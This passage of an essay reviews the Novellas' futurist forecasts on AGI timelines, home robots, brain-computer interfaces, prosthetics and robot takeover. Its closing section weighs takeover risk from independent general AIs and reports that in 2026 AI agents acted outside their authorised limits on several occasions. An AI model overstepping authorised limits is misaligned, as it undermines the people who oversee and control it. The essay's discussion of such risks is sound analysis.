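By late 2026, DeepMind's leaders expected AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expected it within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, according to Digg, Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

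| Forecast | Made in | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAL remark, counted from 2001 | 2022 | 2051–2101 |
| Doubling or tripling rule, applied to the film | 2022 | 2034–2067 |
| AI Impacts survey, even chance | 2022 | About 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, even chance | 2023 | 2047 |
| Steven Novella | 2024 | 2044–2054 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | 2028–2029 |
| Shane Legg, 65 per cent chance | 2026 | Before 2028 |

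These forecasts use different definitions, and both Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI. Not everyone agrees with them. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's estimate of its own progress with a prominent cognitive scientist's view that AGI is nowhere close. But even if Hassabis is too optimistic by the Novellas' usual factor of two or three, AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2035.

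AI's current abilities make the early dates believable. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fifty unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. Infobae, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

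Sloan concludes that general AI is already here and that nobody will ever know exactly when it arrived, which would mean that AI has already reached the Novellas' goal. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the case of scholars who argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". If they are right, AI reached the goal at least eight years before the earliest date the book's rule gives for HAL, and 25 years before the earliest date implied by the remark about the film.

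Even judging by ability alone, there are reasons for caution, because the physics problems were well defined and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review Claude's work. *The irresistible impulse to predict* also proposed an easier test than the patent test, which is to hold one's own at a meeting of a well-read book club. Current chatbots would pass it. But a US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, so no machine can now pass the patent test in the United States, whatever it invents.

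The book's phrase "fully sapient" sets a different standard, and proofs and programs can't settle whether a machine meets it. The same difficulty comes up in *2001*, when a television interviewer asks whether HAL has feelings and an astronaut answers that it acts as if it does, but that he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say.

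## How have its forecasts about robots and brain-machine interfaces held up?

The Novellas' caution about robots in the home has held up much better than their timing for general AI. Brain-machine interfaces have also developed roughly as they expected, with quick progress in reading brain signals. Their answer to fears of a robot takeover is weaker, because it depends on people merging with machines before AI becomes dangerous.

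### Asimov's robot housemaid

In 1964 Isaac Asimov predicted that IBM might exhibit a robot housemaid at a world's fair in 2014. It would be "large, clumsy, slow-moving", but able to tidy, clean and work household appliances. Visitors would scatter debris to watch it sort what to throw away from what to set aside. Novella and colleagues call Asimov's predictions at least half a century premature, which puts the housemaid in 2064 or later.

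That judgment is too harsh, because Asimov was describing an exhibit, not a product. In 2010 researchers at Berkeley got a robot called PR2 to fold towels it had never handled before, at about 25 minutes a towel. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket, though they sometimes failed. The company ran these tests itself, but such a robot would have met most of Asimov's description, about eleven years late.

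The book's forecasts have held up better for robots that people can buy and leave alone with the housework. Lit Hub's *So, What Exactly Does Our Robot Future Look Like?* reprints a long extract that includes these forecasts. Factories suit robots because the tasks are predictable and engineers can design the building around the machine. Homes are chaotic and full of breakable things, children and pets. Novella therefore thought it premature to expect an all-purpose robot butler soon, and wrote that it would take "much longer than most futurists have imagined". Such a robot would also have to cost less than doing the chores yourself or hiring someone.

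In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it throughout. 1X promised that NEO would do more by itself once it reached customers, with remote operators helping on unfamiliar chores. But since a person was already controlling the robot in Stern's test, smarter AI would not have removed all of the delay.

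Robots working without a human operator did poorly in an independent contest the same year, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set fifty household jobs in simulated homes. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished jobs. These results are about a year old, and robots are improving. The book's near future runs until at least 2032, so the forecast could still prove wrong.

Chatbots got so far ahead of robots because language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of how hands move and what they feel. Companies have to collect much of this data by having people operate robots for hours. Rodney Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that videos of people at work will not teach humanoid robots to be dexterous, because video leaves out touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors.

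Novella expected single-purpose robots to come first, such as kitchen arms that cook whole recipes or a machine that washes, irons and folds laundry. This has partly happened. In 2025 Roborock began selling a robot vacuum with a small arm for picking up socks. But two companies developing laundry-folding machines had failed before the book came out, and several well-funded companies are now building general-purpose humanoids. One AI model can learn many chores, which makes a single adaptable robot more attractive than several specialised ones.

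The book was more optimistic about robots as companions, which don't have to handle fragile objects. Lit Hub's extract describes robot pets that double as burglar alarms, and humanlike companions with "sophisticated chat-bot functions" that would be great listeners. Novella reasoned that our brains treat anything that moves under its own power as alive, and respond with real emotion. Many people have since formed attachments to chatbots, which have no bodies, so he was right that machines could be good listeners but overestimated how much a body would matter.

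### Reading signals out of the brain

When a paralysed person tries to speak, neurons in the speech area of the brain still fire even if the muscles don't respond. Surgeons can place electrodes there to record this activity. A neural network then estimates, many times a second, which speech sound the person is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into the most likely words.

The best evidence that this works outside a laboratory comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job.

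The table compares his results with other ways of communicating. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the speeds for phone typing, conversation and the fastest earlier implant, and *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives that implant's error rate.

| Method | Words per minute | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
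| His head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | – |
| His implant, prompted sentences, voiced | 30.6 | Over 99% of words |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | – |
| His implant, prompted sentences, silent | 49.7 | 96.5% of words |
| His implant, everyday use | 56 | 92% of sentences at least mostly right |
| Fastest earlier implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | About 75% of words |
| Natural conversation | 160 | – |

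Accuracy was highest when he tried to make sound, but he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring. In everyday use, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13 per cent himself. That is well short of healthy speech, but he communicated almost nine times as fast as with the head mouse.

Card and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one person. His 256 electrodes connect by wires through the skin to a cart carrying four computers, and his carers needed about twenty minutes a day to set up the system. He also kept using an eye tracker for the system's own menus. In tests, the eye tracker was better than the implant at selecting large targets, but the implant was far better with small ones. The eye tracker's continued use fits the book's warning about its second fallacy, forgetting that old technology persists.

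Other groups are trying to eliminate the wires and restore speech. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first person to receive its fully implanted device, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. On the same day, NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) described an implant that controls an avatar's speech and upper-body gestures together.

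In November, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported on a system that turns brain signals directly into sound, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. A 58-year-old former singer used the technology to sing a scale. For a 46-year-old man, a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94 per cent, though outside experts still wanted to see real-time tests.

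Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has the most participants of these, though its implant is still experimental. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, got his in January 2024 and uses it to move a cursor. Seven people had surgery at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026, the company had more than thirty participants and American approval to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

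The chemistry teacher who wrote *Tomorrow's Science Today* was sceptical of brain-machine interfaces until *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* persuaded him that signals could travel from brain to device. Trials since then have supported the book's claim.

### Writing signals in

The same reader stayed doubtful about devices that send signals into the nervous system. For some kinds he was too doubtful, because such devices succeeded commercially before those that read signals out. More than a million people have received cochlear implants. In 2025 researchers published a trial of PRIMA, a chip that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Special glasses film the scene and project it onto the chip, which stimulates the remaining cells. Of 38 people who received it, 32 completed a year, and 26 of those could see meaningfully better.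 The restored vision is black and white, and reading with it takes training.

Both devices rely on surviving nerve cells to carry the signal to the brain. Producing sensations by stimulating the brain directly is much harder, because each electrode affects many neurons at once and nobody knows the pattern that would produce a full picture. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers used several electrodes together to make people with paralysis feel an edge, or something moving across the skin of a hand. Researchers reported in 2021 that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could see spots of light and recognise some letters.

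In chapter 1 Novella remembers expecting, as a boy, that scientists would soon be "beaming vivid experiences directly into our brains". A few letters made of dots fall far short of that. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes speech implants as one-directional, with no stimulation of the brain to tell the user how the words are coming out.

### The six-million-dollar limbs

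Chapter 1 also says that prosthetic limbs like those of Steve Austin, the hero of the 1970s television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, are "still not even close to achievable". Austin's bionic legs let him run at 60 miles an hour, and his arm could lift enormous weights. That is still true of such limbs. A stronger motor wouldn't be enough, because an arm that lifts a car also loads the wearer's human shoulder and spine.

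"Not even close" was already too pessimistic in 2022 for limbs that only replace what a person has lost. The year before, researchers in Pittsburgh had given a paralysed man a robotic arm that he controlled through one set of electrodes and felt through another. With the sense of touch switched on, he completed tasks in about half the time. In 2024 a team at MIT reported on seven people with below-knee amputations whose surgeons had reconnected pairs of muscles in the remaining part of the leg. Signals from those muscles controlled a powered ankle without a brain implant, and the seven could walk as fast as people without amputations.

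Neuralink has also announced that trial participants have begun to control "assistive robotic arms", according to *Musk’s Neuralink patients control robotic arms with brain (2025)*. These arms are separate machines near the user, and the announcement is the company's account of its own work. The book's longer-range forecasts go much further. Among them, Kirkus Reviews mentions replacement parts far better than today's titanium knees, and even extra limbs. Nothing since 2022 has ruled those out or brought them visibly near.

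### Would merging make a robot takeover impossible?

In their Next Big Idea Club summary, the Novellas expect biology to become more mechanical and machines more biological until the distinction blurs. People and machines might then merge, and the question of which will defeat the other could become obsolete. People who fear a robot takeover make a mistake the Novellas find throughout futurism. They imagine today's people in tomorrow's world, with humans as they are now facing much better versions of present machines.

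In the extract on robots, Novella calls the fear of a robot uprising "largely irrational", because robots will become part of our civilisation. But he concedes that such an uprising would really be an AI uprising, and that the problem is never the robots but "the independent general AIs that control them". Slow progress in robot hands is therefore little reassurance. The merging argument works only if people merge with machines before independent general AIs become powerful enough to be dangerous.

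The book's own timing suggests that people will live alongside general AI for at least two decades before they can fully merge with it. The book places "essentially complete" brain-machine interfaces in the far future, which means after 2122, while its remark about HAL 9000 implies a thinking computer between 2051 and 2101. Recent forecasts of AGI make the gap much longer.

Events since 2022 point the same way. Speech implants have become much more accurate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports an error rate of 23.8 per cent for an earlier implant with a 125,000-word vocabulary, while the man in the 2026 study got under 1 per cent wrong on prompted sentences with a vocabulary of the same size. Better AI produced part of that gain, so progress in AI does help people connect to machines. But the implants are hardly any faster, and every new user needs brain surgery.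 Over the same period, AI software went from writing unreliable essays to doing research-level mathematics, and a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day.

It is also unclear how much a healthy person would gain. Silicon Valley calls the union of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge", and Vance's *The Merge* presents Arbaugh as its beginning. But Arbaugh's implant lets him do things on a computer that most people can already do with their hands. A researcher quoted by techyes calls it a "false assumption" that implants will decode the brain faster than we can type or move. If he is right, an implant would not let a healthy person instruct an AI any faster than talking to it. Merging would also not remove the AIs that stayed separate, which Novella identifies as the problem.

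In the Novellas' defence, they say only that people "might" merge with machines, and they are looking centuries ahead. Merging also may not require surgery. People who do most of their work through AI systems are already "enmeshed" with them, to use Novella's word, and this kind of merging has kept pace with AI because it consists of using the AI itself. People enmeshed in this way have a strong interest in keeping AI under control, but being enmeshed doesn't enable them to do it. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised limits on several occasions, even while people were working closely with them.

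A better reply draws on the Novellas' view that people's choices shape the future. People can decide whether to build independent general AIs, how much to let them do and how carefully to test them first, all without implants. But if the outcome depends on such choices, fear of a bad outcome is a reason to choose carefully. The Novellas also say that robots "could take over the world", and expect the real future to fall somewhere between the best and worst cases. Those statements are hard to reconcile with calling the fear largely irrational.
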